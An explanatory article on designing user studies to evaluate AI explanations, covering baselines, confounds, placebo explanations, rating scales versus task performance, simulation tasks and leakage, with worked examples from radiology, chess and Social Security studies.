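# Designing Human-Subject Experiments to Evaluate Explanations: Confounds, Time Costs and the Human-Produced Baseline

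## What a user study of explanations is and the three design problems it faces

An explanation of an AI system's output is information given to a person about why the system produced that output. It can be a set of highlighted words, a heat map over an image, a few similar examples or a written reason. Large AI models use too many internal numbers for anyone to follow their calculations by eye, and the field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods that generate explanations of their outputs. To test whether these explanations help people, researchers run user studies, which are experiments in which people use explanations while the researchers measure their ratings, answers or decisions.

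Suppose a radiologist reads a CT scan with help from an AI system that outputs a diagnosis and a paragraph of reasons, and the radiologist reaches the right answer. The reasons may have helped, but the radiologist might also have reached the same answer alone, or copied the diagnosis without reading the paragraph. To find out, we would need to know what this radiologist would have answered without the reasons, which nobody can observe. An experiment instead compares groups of radiologists who ideally differ only in whether they saw the reasons.

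Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and gave each of them the same 20 patient cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. A second saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A third saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and a fourth saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications. The radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. The 7.2-point difference measures the value of the reasons only if the two groups did not differ in other ways that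 affected their scores.

### Three levels of evaluation

Much of the vocabulary for such studies comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In their view, researchers at the time largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Some showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that people must be able to understand it. Others declared a class of models, such as short lists of rules, understandable and then looked for the best model in it. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed sorting evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

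In an application-grounded evaluation, the real task is carried out by domain experts, people who do that task or closely related work professionally. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher counts the errors they catch or the new facts they find. A shorter or partial version of the task is also acceptable, because it saves time and makes more experts willing to take part.

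A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, which later writers often call a proxy task. Lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict what the model will output for a given input (forward simulation), or work out what change to the input would alter the output (counterfactual simulation). Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. The researcher computes a formal measure, such as how few features a model uses, and treats it as a stand-in for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question. Their general rule was that the evaluation should match the claim, so a paper about a particular application needs evidence from that application or something close to it.

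They also named, in about a sentence each, the problems of designing a user study. A human experiment has to minimise "confounding factors, consumed time, and other resources". When domain experts take part, an important baseline is how well human-produced explanations (those people wrote or marked) help other people do the same task.

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. A simpler task with lay participants saves time, but the result may not apply to the real task. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 papers with user studies, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) warn that even slight differences between the proxy task and the real one may invalidate the findings. Human-produced explanations make a result easier to interpret, but somebody has to write them, and another group of participants has to read them.

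### Conditions, baselines and confounds

In a hypothetical study, a hospital has a program that reads chest X-rays and gives a diagnosis with a written reason. A researcher collects 20 X-rays for which later tests established the true diagnosis. The program diagnoses 15 of them correctly. Eighty doctors each diagnose the X-rays in one of four conditions, or versions of the experiment.

| Condition | What the doctor sees | Average accuracy (invented) |
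|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | The image | 65% |
| Diagnosis | The image and the program's diagnosis | 74% |
| Program's reason | The image, the diagnosis and the program's reason | 76% |
| Human reason | The image, the diagnosis and a reason that a radiologist wrote | 82% |

The baseline is the condition the researcher compares the explanation against, and the choice of baseline can determine a study's main result. Doctors score 9 points higher when they see the program's diagnosis with the X-ray than when they see the X-ray alone, and 2 points higher still when they also see the program's reason. If the baseline were the X-ray alone, the reason would seem to add all 11 points.

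Real experiments show much the same pattern. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies and expressed their results as standardised differences, meaning the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People given AI advice with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52, but outperformed people given AI advice without an explanation by only 0.09. Some studies have neither baseline and only compare explanations with each other. Rong and colleagues point out that one explanation always comes out best in such studies, but the result doesn't show whether it is better than no explanation.

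The human-reason condition helps the researcher interpret a small gain. If the program's reasons add only 2 points, the reasons may be poor, or the X-rays may be of a kind where no explanation helps much. In the invented study, a radiologist's reasons add 8 points, four times as much, so better explanations can help with these X-rays. If the radiologist's reasons had also added only 2 points, the researcher would have less evidence that the program's reasons were poor.

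All of this assumes that the groups were alike to begin with. If the doctors could pick their own condition, the more experienced ones might prefer to work without the program, and their skill would then look like an effect of the condition. Assigning doctors at random, by coin toss or computer, prevents this. The groups will still differ somewhat by chance, but these differences favour no particular condition, they shrink as the groups grow, and statistical tests can allow for them.

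A confound is something other than the explanation's content that differs between conditions and could produce the result. Random assignment deals with differences between the people, but not with differences between the materials they are given. For example, the printed reason might take half a minute to read, so that doctors in that condition spend longer with the image on the screen, or the version of the program that prints reasons might also make slightly better diagnoses. In either case, accuracy could rise even if the reasons were worthless.

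Something close to the second possibility happened in the radiology experiment. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, and GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly (80%) with the reasoning and 15 (75%) without it. A radiologist who copied every diagnosis without reading the reasoning would therefore have scored 5 points higher in the reasoning condition, which is a large part of the 7.2 points. The reasoning was also about three times as long as the plain output, averaging 189 words rather than 63.

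Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, and the advantage of the reasoning over the plain output remained significant. When they kept only the cases in which the AI's correctness was the same in every condition, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the plain output, and they found no significant effect of the reasoning. They note that this restriction also excludes cases where the AI's support made a larger difference. The experiment is good evidence that the step-by-step output as a whole helped these radiologists, but weaker evidence that the reasons themselves helped. A hospital choosing between two products may care only about the overall benefit, but a researcher studying explanations would do better to show identical diagnoses in both conditions and vary only the reasons.

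The invented study has a between-subjects design, because each doctor works in a single condition. Slightly more than 55% of the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed used this design. About 30% used a within-subjects design, in which each participant went through all the conditions. The remaining 15% or so mixed the two. For instance, half of the doctors might never see a reason, while the other half see several kinds of reason one after another.

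A within-subjects design compares each doctor with themselves across conditions, so differences in skill between doctors largely cancel out. This design needs fewer people, so researchers often choose it when participants are scarce. Its drawback is that earlier conditions affect later ones. A doctor who has already seen an X-ray can't judge it afresh, so each condition needs its own set of X-rays, and the researcher has to vary across doctors which set goes with which condition and which condition comes first.

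Rotation does not stop participants from carrying what they learn in one condition into the next. A doctor who learns from the printed reasons that the program misreads old fractures will still know this when the reasons are removed. The doctor's work in the diagnosis condition then benefits from explanations that condition was supposed to lack, which shrinks the measured effect of the reasons. Haag excluded studies in which the same people worked under several kinds of decision support because of such learning and carryover effects.

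### Explanations that persuade and explanations that are faithful

Even a study without confounds can leave open whether an explanation is faithful or only persuasive. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports how the model arrived at its output, and persuasive if it moves people to accept the output, whether or not the output is right. An explanation can have either property without the other.

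Suppose the X-ray program has learned a shortcut and predicts pneumonia from a mark that portable scanners leave in the corner of the image. Hospitals use these scanners for patients too ill to leave their beds, and such patients often have pneumonia. The program's printed explanation, however, cites clouding in the lower left lung. Doctors look there, see some clouding, accept the diagnosis and are usually right. Their accuracy goes up, so the researchers count the explanation as a success. It did help the doctors diagnose patients, but it was false as an account of how the program works. The researchers cannot detect this because they compare the doctors' answers only with the patients' true diagnoses.

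Cases in which the AI is wrong help with part of this problem. If doctors accept wrong diagnoses more often when given a reason, the reason is persuading them without informing them. In the radiology experiment, participants who saw step-by-step reasoning followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% or 30.6% for those who saw the plain output, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. So the reasoning did not make errors noticeably more convincing. The ranked list did make them more convincing, as participants who saw it followed a wrong top diagnosis in 63.3% or 80.0% of cases.

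The medical correctness of the explanation had only a limited influence on whether the radiologists followed the advice. Accuracy scores from radiologists could not settle the separate question of whether GPT-4 had actually reached its diagnoses by the steps it printed.

A user study of faithfulness needs explanations whose faithfulness is known in advance. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 participants explanations constructed to be 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct about a model. The participants classified artificial time series, so neither prior knowledge nor visual intuition could help them. Researchers commonly assume that more faithful explanations produce better understanding, but according to Baer and colleagues, nobody had tested this at controlled levels of faithfulness before. Such control is much harder to get with a large model on a real task, because researchers usually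 have no true account of the model's reasoning.

### How often researchers run such studies, and how well

Most papers that propose explanations never test them on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these had phrases in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, such as "user interview" or "human feedback". The team read the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had evaluated their method with people, which is 0.7% of the original total.

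The figure is almost certainly too low. The search terms paired words like "user" and "human" with "experiment", "test", "evaluation" and a few other words, but not with "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". In *Position*, a paper calling for better user studies, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) assembled 607 explainable AI papers that contained one, nearly five times as many. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed papers, but say that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated with users. The share depends on which papers are counted, but by any of these figures, most papers do not include studies with people.

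Many of the existing studies are also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not give the number of participants. College students often stood in for the pilots, doctors or security specialists who were supposed to use the explanations, and some papers relied on two or three experts. Some asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable, or compared the method with an explanation that had obvious grammatical or logical faults. Pičulin and colleagues found similar problems in their larger collection, where most studies had shortcomings such as missing baselines, no placebo explanations (text or highlighting that looks like an explanation but carries no useful information), and participants and settings far removed from real use.

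Medicine does little better, even though the stakes are high and the intended users are easy to identify. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They concluded that such evaluation is growing but remains methodologically fragile. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias, and they excluded another 90 papers because no health professional helped judge the explanations.

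Poor design also seems to inflate the measured benefit of explanations. Haag rated each study in the meta-analysis for risk of bias, and the most common concern was that authors said too little about how they had assigned participants to groups. In studies with a low risk of bias, explanations added 0.05 to the benefit of AI advice alone, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The figure was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk, so the 0.28 is a rough estimate, but leaving them out lowers the overall estimate from 0.09 to 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

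## Asking people to rate explanations, and the placebo control

In the simplest user study, researchers show people an explanation and ask what they think of it. Participants rate how much they agree with a few statements, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, and the researchers average the ratings into a score. This is quick, and the researchers don't need to know which of the system's outputs were right.

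### What ratings and preferences measure

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a common set of statements for rating explanations. In the version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), participants rate from 1 to 5 whether the explanation tells them how the system works and how to use it, is satisfying, is detailed and complete enough, serves their goals, and shows how accurate the system is. The version in the user study *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) also has an eighth statement, on whether the explanations help people judge when to trust the model. The scale measures how well users feel they understand the system, but *Measures for explainable AI* warns that people can feel satisfied while their understanding is patchy or wrong.

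Trust scales work in the same way. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) drew on a questionnaire with six statements about trust and five about distrust, each with seven possible answers. A high score means that people say they trust the system, which is desirable only if the system is trustworthy. Similarly, questions about perceived understanding measure only whether people think they understand.

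These questions overlap more than they appear to. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) asked 167 people whether a model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. A single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the answers, so the five questions mostly measured one general impression. A study that reports gains in satisfaction, understandability and trust may therefore have measured the same gain three times.

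In a forced-choice study, participants see two explanations of the same output and must pick the better one. Each explanation's score is the share of choices it wins, and 50% means no preference. Some people give higher ratings than others on a five-point scale, and a forced choice removes this difference. But a useless explanation can still win, for instance because it is better written.

Both methods give good evidence of what people like and will accept. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, had 166 people rate two kinds of explanation for a program that detects fake product reviews. One kind highlighted the words that had influenced the program most. The other was a text written by a language model around the clues that people in earlier interviews had said they look for. Participants rated the texts higher on understandability,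 satisfaction and perceived trust, among other measures. A shopping site could reasonably conclude that its customers would rather read the text, but not that they would spot more fake reviews. The ratings also don't show what people liked about the texts. They may have liked the clues from the interviews, or they might have rated any fluent paragraph highly.

### Empty reasons, from the photocopier to the app

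Medical researchers face a similar problem, because patients may feel better merely from having taken a pill. They therefore give some patients a sugar pill and compare the drug's effect with that. A placebo explanation serves the same purpose in a user study. The idea goes back to an experiment with a photocopier.

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, sent experimenters to ask 120 adults at a university copying machine to let them go first. Some experimenters gave no reason. Others added "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier, or "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more.

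| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones, which popular retellings tend to leave out. Each percentage is also based on only 15 to 25 people. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculated that the 33-point effect on small favours has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 14 points. Over both kinds of favour, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 points. Gelman also describes partial replications by the psychologist Folkes, which used somewhat different wording and did not reproduce the pattern. Langer's team replied that people are "sometimes mindful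 and sometimes not". The experiment gave later researchers a useful control condition, but it's weak evidence that any reason is enough to get people to agree.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to AI. They built a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real explanations, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and gave the system's certainty about its recommendation.

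For lunch the app recommended a salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating of trust in the algorithm and its recommendations was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebos and 5 with real explanations. Half of the apparent gain in trust came with text that contained no information. On each of the other four trust questions, the median was the same with placebos as with real explanations.

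Groups of ten are too small to establish much, and Eiband and colleagues described their results without testing them for significance. But their advice doesn't depend on those results. They recommended comparing explanations with a placebo as well as with no explanation, because only the placebo comparison isolates the effect of the content.

### How to build a placebo

A good placebo resembles the explanation under test in everything except useful content. If the explanation is text, the researcher can write sentences that restate what the reader already knows, as in the nutrition app. These should be about as long as the real ones and appear at the same point in the task, or reading time becomes a confound.

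When an explanation is a picture of which inputs mattered, researchers can make a placebo version by assigning the importance at random. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) did this in an experiment with 796 online participants. Each participant saw explanations of two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings, then had to choose the more accurate model. The explanations were bar charts of how much each feature of a listing had mattered, and in the placebo condition the lengths of the bars were random.

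People who see random bars, the placebo, should be right half the time. With one version of the data they were right 49.5% of the time, but with another they were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants in the second case chose the model with the smaller error printed on the screen, an unintended cue that gave the correct answer in six of the ten examples. SHAP, a popular method for calculating how much each feature contributed, reached 69.5% on the same data, about 9 points more than random bars. Assuming a baseline of 50% would have made the gain look like almost 20 points.

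A researcher can also shuffle genuine explanations, so that each case comes with an explanation written for a different case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did this with written explanations of forecasts of household electricity use. The readers were language models standing in for people, and they became more confident when a text was present, whatever it contained. The study is therefore more useful as an example of the method than as evidence of how people behave.

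Shuffling keeps the length, style and vocabulary the same, but a shuffled explanation can be visibly wrong, for example by citing a cold winter week when the forecast is for July. Random highlighting has the same problem when it marks words that plainly don't matter. Participants who notice may start to distrust the system, and a real explanation will then look better than it is because it is being compared with a harmful placebo. Even plausible placebos can fail to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when it came with bogus explanations than when it came with none.

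### Chess puzzles and pension choices

Researchers can also use placebos to check the ratings themselves. If people learn more from useful explanations than from empty ones but rate the two alike, ratings are a poor guide to usefulness. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tried this by teaching online participants two chess tactics, the fork (attacking two pieces at once) and the pin (attacking a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it). Participants worked through up to ten practice puzzles and then five test puzzles without help.

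When a participant made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the best one. One group received only the recommendation. A second group also received a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third received a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations, so the experiment tested ways of measuring explanations rather than any AI method for producing them.

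Participants earned a bonus for the test puzzles. In a pilot, only puzzles solved without mistakes counted, and people stopped taking care once they had made a mistake. In the main study, each mistake cost 20% of a puzzle's bonus. The researchers multiplied the number of moves by the number of seconds and scored each attempt as 1 divided by the square root of that product, so two moves in 50 seconds scored 0.1.

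Of the 108 people who began, 97 attempted test puzzles. The researchers then removed attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which left 70 people and 208 of the 371 test attempts. The filtering removed almost the same share of attempts in each group, which makes it less likely to have distorted the comparison.

The average test score was 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after placebos and 0.110 after no explanations. The difference between useful explanations and placebos was statistically significant (p = 0.024, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time), but the difference between useful explanations and none was not. The placebo group scored highest during practice, at 0.130, so without a separate test the placebos might have appeared most effective.

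Afterwards the participants rated the practice section, the program and the power of its explanations on seven-point scales. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups. On this evidence, a survey alone would have missed the difference in test scores.

Shymanski and colleagues had also claimed more broadly that nearly any coherent explanation will satisfy people more than none. Their data do not support this claim, because the placebos were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation. The interface may have contributed to this result, since most of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared. Only about 30 people in each group answered the survey, so it could also have missed real differences, and it could not show that people found the placebos and the useful explanations equally satisfying.

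Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) dealt with part of this problem in a December follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction*. They asked 189 people, 63 in each group, to choose the age at which someone should claim US Social Security retirement benefits to get the largest total payout. The placebos mainly restated known facts. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebo was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", while the useful explanation was that this person would live long and so gain from higher monthly payments. The team regards random or false explanations as separate from placebos and generally unsuitable as a baseline.

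In the test, participants missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 years after placebos and 2.87 years after none. Useful explanations again did significantly better than placebos. The difference between useful explanations and none was not significant on this measure (p = 0.073), but participants earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy after useful explanations than after none (p = 0.036).

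This time the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin. With a margin of half a point on the seven-point scale, people were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether it gave placebos or useful explanations, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.048). For the perceived power of the explanations, the tests established neither a difference nor equivalence. Placebos again did not make the practice section significantly more satisfying than no explanation. The mere presence of an explanation may have raised trust in the small nutrition study, but two larger experiments did not find the same effect on satisfaction.

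Participants who did better on the test tended to be more satisfied with the practice section. The correlation between satisfaction and test error was −0.39, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Many participants may just have been reporting their results, because they had already seen their errors and bonuses when they filled in the survey, and one of the "satisfaction" statements was that the practice section had prepared them well for the test.

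### Explaining the right answer

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) collected ratings before the test, so participants could not base their ratings on their scores. All 400 participants were adults who had failed a screening question on writing equations for fencing problems. They practised on three more problems, such as writing an equation for a yard with 500 feet of fence and a ten-foot gate. After each answer, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a general explanation of why it was correct, and a third saw that explanation plus a language model's account of the participant's mistake. The fourth group chatted with a language model that asked guiding questions until they found the answer or ran out of turns.

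Taken together, the three groups that saw some form of explanation rated the feedback 0.45 standard deviations more effective than the group that saw only the correct answer, and they felt better prepared. But they had no statistically reliable advantage on test questions that resembled the practice problems (p = 0.094) or on two further questions.

This comparison overstates the benefit of the written explanations because it pools them with the chat. The chat group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two groups with only written explanations, so those two groups must have gained less over the bare answer than the pooled result. Participants also rated the chat higher. Without it, the written explanations' advantage in ratings is about 0.34 standard deviations, which is still sizeable.

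A p-value of 0.094 doesn't prove that the explanations were useless. Asher and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which detailed feedback usually beat a bare correct answer, and they suggest that beginners may be least able to use an explanation. Still, participants were much more confident that the explanations helped than the test scores justified.

### Ratings compared with computed metrics

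Many researchers score explanations with a formula instead of using human participants. Liedeker and colleagues examined whether such scores agree with people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the input would have changed the model's output. For example, an explanation might state that the model would have classified a mushroom as edible if the mushroom had not smelled of fish.

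The team generated 85 of these explanations for models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Each participant rated 12, which gave about 24 sets of ratings per explanation. The researchers then computed seven standard metrics, including sparsity (how many features change), proximity (how far the altered case lies from the original) and diversity (how unrelated the changed features are to each other).

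Of the seven metrics, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating across all 85 explanations, at 0.31. It compares how close the altered case is to typical members of its new class and to those of other classes. The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1. Some correlations were stronger within single datasets, but they were inconsistent across datasets. Diversity correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity, and no metric correlated significantly with any rating for heart disease. The team also tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the metrics. On average, every type of prediction model they reported did worse than guessing the mean rating.

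Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom data. But the direction of this preference is uncertain, because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no" on their answer scale, and they do not report reversing it. If they did not reverse it, the mushroom data point to a preference for more changes. The datasets disagree either way.

With only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. Participants also agreed little with each other, which weakens any correlation with their ratings. The results still show that nobody should assume these metrics can stand in for people's opinions. They don't show whether the metrics or the opinions better indicate which explanations help, because participants had no task that an explanation could have helped them with.

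### When ratings are worth collecting

An explanation can't help people who won't read it, and ratings are a cheap way to find out whether people will put up with it. If most participants find a text confusing, the researcher can rewrite it before paying doctors to use it in a longer experiment. Sometimes the user's experience also matters in its own right, as with a tutor that students are free to stop using. In the tutoring experiment, the chat took nearly twice as long as the written explanations, but participants found it more interesting and less frustrating.

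Higher ratings can also accompany better performance. The chat group rated its feedback higher than the groups with written explanations rated theirs, and it learned somewhat more. In the Social Security study, people who rated the explanations as more powerful tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), although their ratings may again reflect what they knew of their results.

A high rating does not prove that an explanation helps people. Beginners are especially poor judges, because recognising a good explanation of a chess move takes some of the knowledge that the explanation is meant to supply. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2020 that ratings also failed to predict how accurately people made decisions with AI advice. People can even misjudge their own understanding. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which participants who had seen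 explanations of a model's individual outputs rated their understanding of the model lower after taking a test on it.

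## Asking people to predict what the model will do

Asking people to predict a model's outputs tests more directly whether they understand it. The X-ray program described earlier relies on the portable scanner's mark, but its explanations cite clouding in the lung. Doctors who believe those explanations will expect it to output pneumonia for a cloudy lung without the mark, so they will score badly.

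### Forward and counterfactual simulation

A forward simulation experiment usually has two phases. In the training phase, participants study a set of inputs and the model's outputs, and one group also sees an explanation of each output. In the test phase, both groups see new inputs, without outputs or explanations, and predict what the model will output. The researcher counts how many predictions match the model's outputs, so if the model labels a husky as a wolf, "wolf" is the right answer. The difference between the groups' scores measures how much the explanations helped participants learn to predict the model.

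Counterfactual simulation starts from an input whose output the participant already knows. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested asking people to edit the input until the output changes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the edits themselves and asked participants to predict the new output, which is easier to do with many examples. In one item, a model had classified this film review as positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers", among other changes. LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to an output, had listed "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words in the original. Both words remained after the edit, so a careful reader could work out that the model would again output "positive".

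Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, kept the original version of the task. Their 340 participants first predicted a model's outputs for wines or mushrooms, and then tried to flip each output by changing one attribute of the item. Accuracy was lower in the second task. For wine, people who had learned from a list of weights (how much each attribute counts) flipped the output in 43.6% of attempts, and people who had learned from a decision tree did so in 26.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with scores on the first task, because someone could get half of those predictions right by tossing a coin but couldn't find an edit that works that way.

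### When people know the right answer

Suppose a model labels photos as "wolf" or "husky" and outputs "wolf" whenever there is snow. Most of the wolves in the test photos stand on snow and most of the huskies don't, so the model labels 18 of the 20 photos correctly. Anna knows both animals well but has learned nothing about the model. She predicts the true animal each time and matches the model on 18 photos. Ben has worked out the snow rule but misjudges the background in three photos, so he matches the model on 17. The researcher then repeats the test with ten photos that the model gets right and ten that it gets wrong.

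| Participant | Model right on 18 of 20 | Model right on 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, who knows the animals | 90% | 50% |
| Ben, who knows the model's rule | 85% | 85% |

Anna seems to understand the model slightly better than Ben does in the first test, but she does no better than chance in the second.

Random assignment spreads people who already predict the model well evenly across the conditions, but if everyone scores 90% without an explanation, an explanation can add at most 10 percentage points. An explanation can also raise scores by teaching people about the subject. If it mentions that wolves have longer legs than dogs, participants will identify more wolves correctly. Their answers will then match those of a mostly correct model more often, even if the model ignores legs.

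Hase and Bansal made correct and incorrect outputs equally common within each class, so participants gained nothing by guessing the true label or by always giving the same answer. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits left the output unchanged. But participants see a model that fails far more often than it would in use, so their scores may not carry over to ordinary cases.

Researchers can also choose material that nobody knows anything about. Bin Rawshan and colleagues did this simply by renaming the model's outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that participants could not use what they knew about poisonous mushrooms. This is harder with photographs. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) mention an earlier study in which some participants reasoned about specific horse-riding equipment, which others presumably knew less about. To avoid this problem, Schuessler and colleagues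 invented two animals.

### When the explanation gives away the output

The other confound specific to this design is leakage, which occurs when participants can read the model's output off the explanation. LIME's explanations, for example, usually come with the predicted output. A participant who sees such an explanation during the test can copy that output and score perfectly without learning how the model works.

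The simplest remedy is to explain only the training cases and hide the explanations during the test. But participants then have to remember what they learned, and some participants in Hase and Bansal's study found this difficult after studying 16 examples. Relying on memory can also change which explanation works better. In the wine task, people predicted 74.8% of the outputs with the decision tree in view, but only 63.9% when they had to recall it. People who had learned the weights predicted 72.3% from memory, and having the weights in view made no significant difference.

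Written reasons are harder to separate from the output, because a good reason usually implies its conclusion. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by testing people on related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will infer that it would also answer "yes" for penguins. The score is the share of such inferences that match the model's actual answers. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, and explanations that people found more plausible did not score higher. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be.

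That experiment had no condition without explanations, so it could not show how much the explanations added. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers in 700, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is small enough that it could easily be chance, though Hong and Roth count it as an improvement. Accuracy varied far more with the wording of the follow-up questions, ranging from 36% to 82% without explanations across seven ways of writing them. Results are mixed when a language model replaces the human predictor. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports gains from such explanations for every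 model it covers, while *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports none for two models without special training.

A statistical adjustment is also possible. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had an observer predict a model's output from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can name the output from the explanation alone. Each item then gets a gain of 1 if the observer is right only with the explanation, −1 if the observer is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The adjusted score gives both kinds of explanation equal weight:

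LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For these, the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, a gain of 30 points. For the other 20, it falls from 60% to 50%, a loss of 10. The plain average gain is 22 points, but the adjusted score is 10.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On a set of common-sense questions, one model's explanations let the observer predict 92.3% of its outputs, compared with 90.1% for explanations people wrote for their own answers. After adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the people's scored 14.7.

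In these comparisons the observer was a small language model. As a check, three of the researchers took the observer's role for 600 items. They agreed with the model about whether an explanation leaked on 78% of the items, but their gains for individual items correlated only weakly with the model's (0.29). In a separate survey, people gave higher ratings to explanations that leaked, which is another reason to distrust ratings.

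The adjusted score limits the effect of leakage but doesn't remove it, because an observer can still gain within the leaking group by copying the answer. The score can also depend heavily on a few items. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-produced explanations leaked about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. In a user study with 100 items of the second kind, half of the score would come from the roughly three explanations that didn't leak.

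### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on film reviews and on census records, from which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. LIME raised participants' accuracy in predicting the model's output on the census records by 11 points, and a method that shows a similar known case raised their accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. These were the only significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Participants always predicted first without explanations and then with them, so some of the gain could have come from practice.

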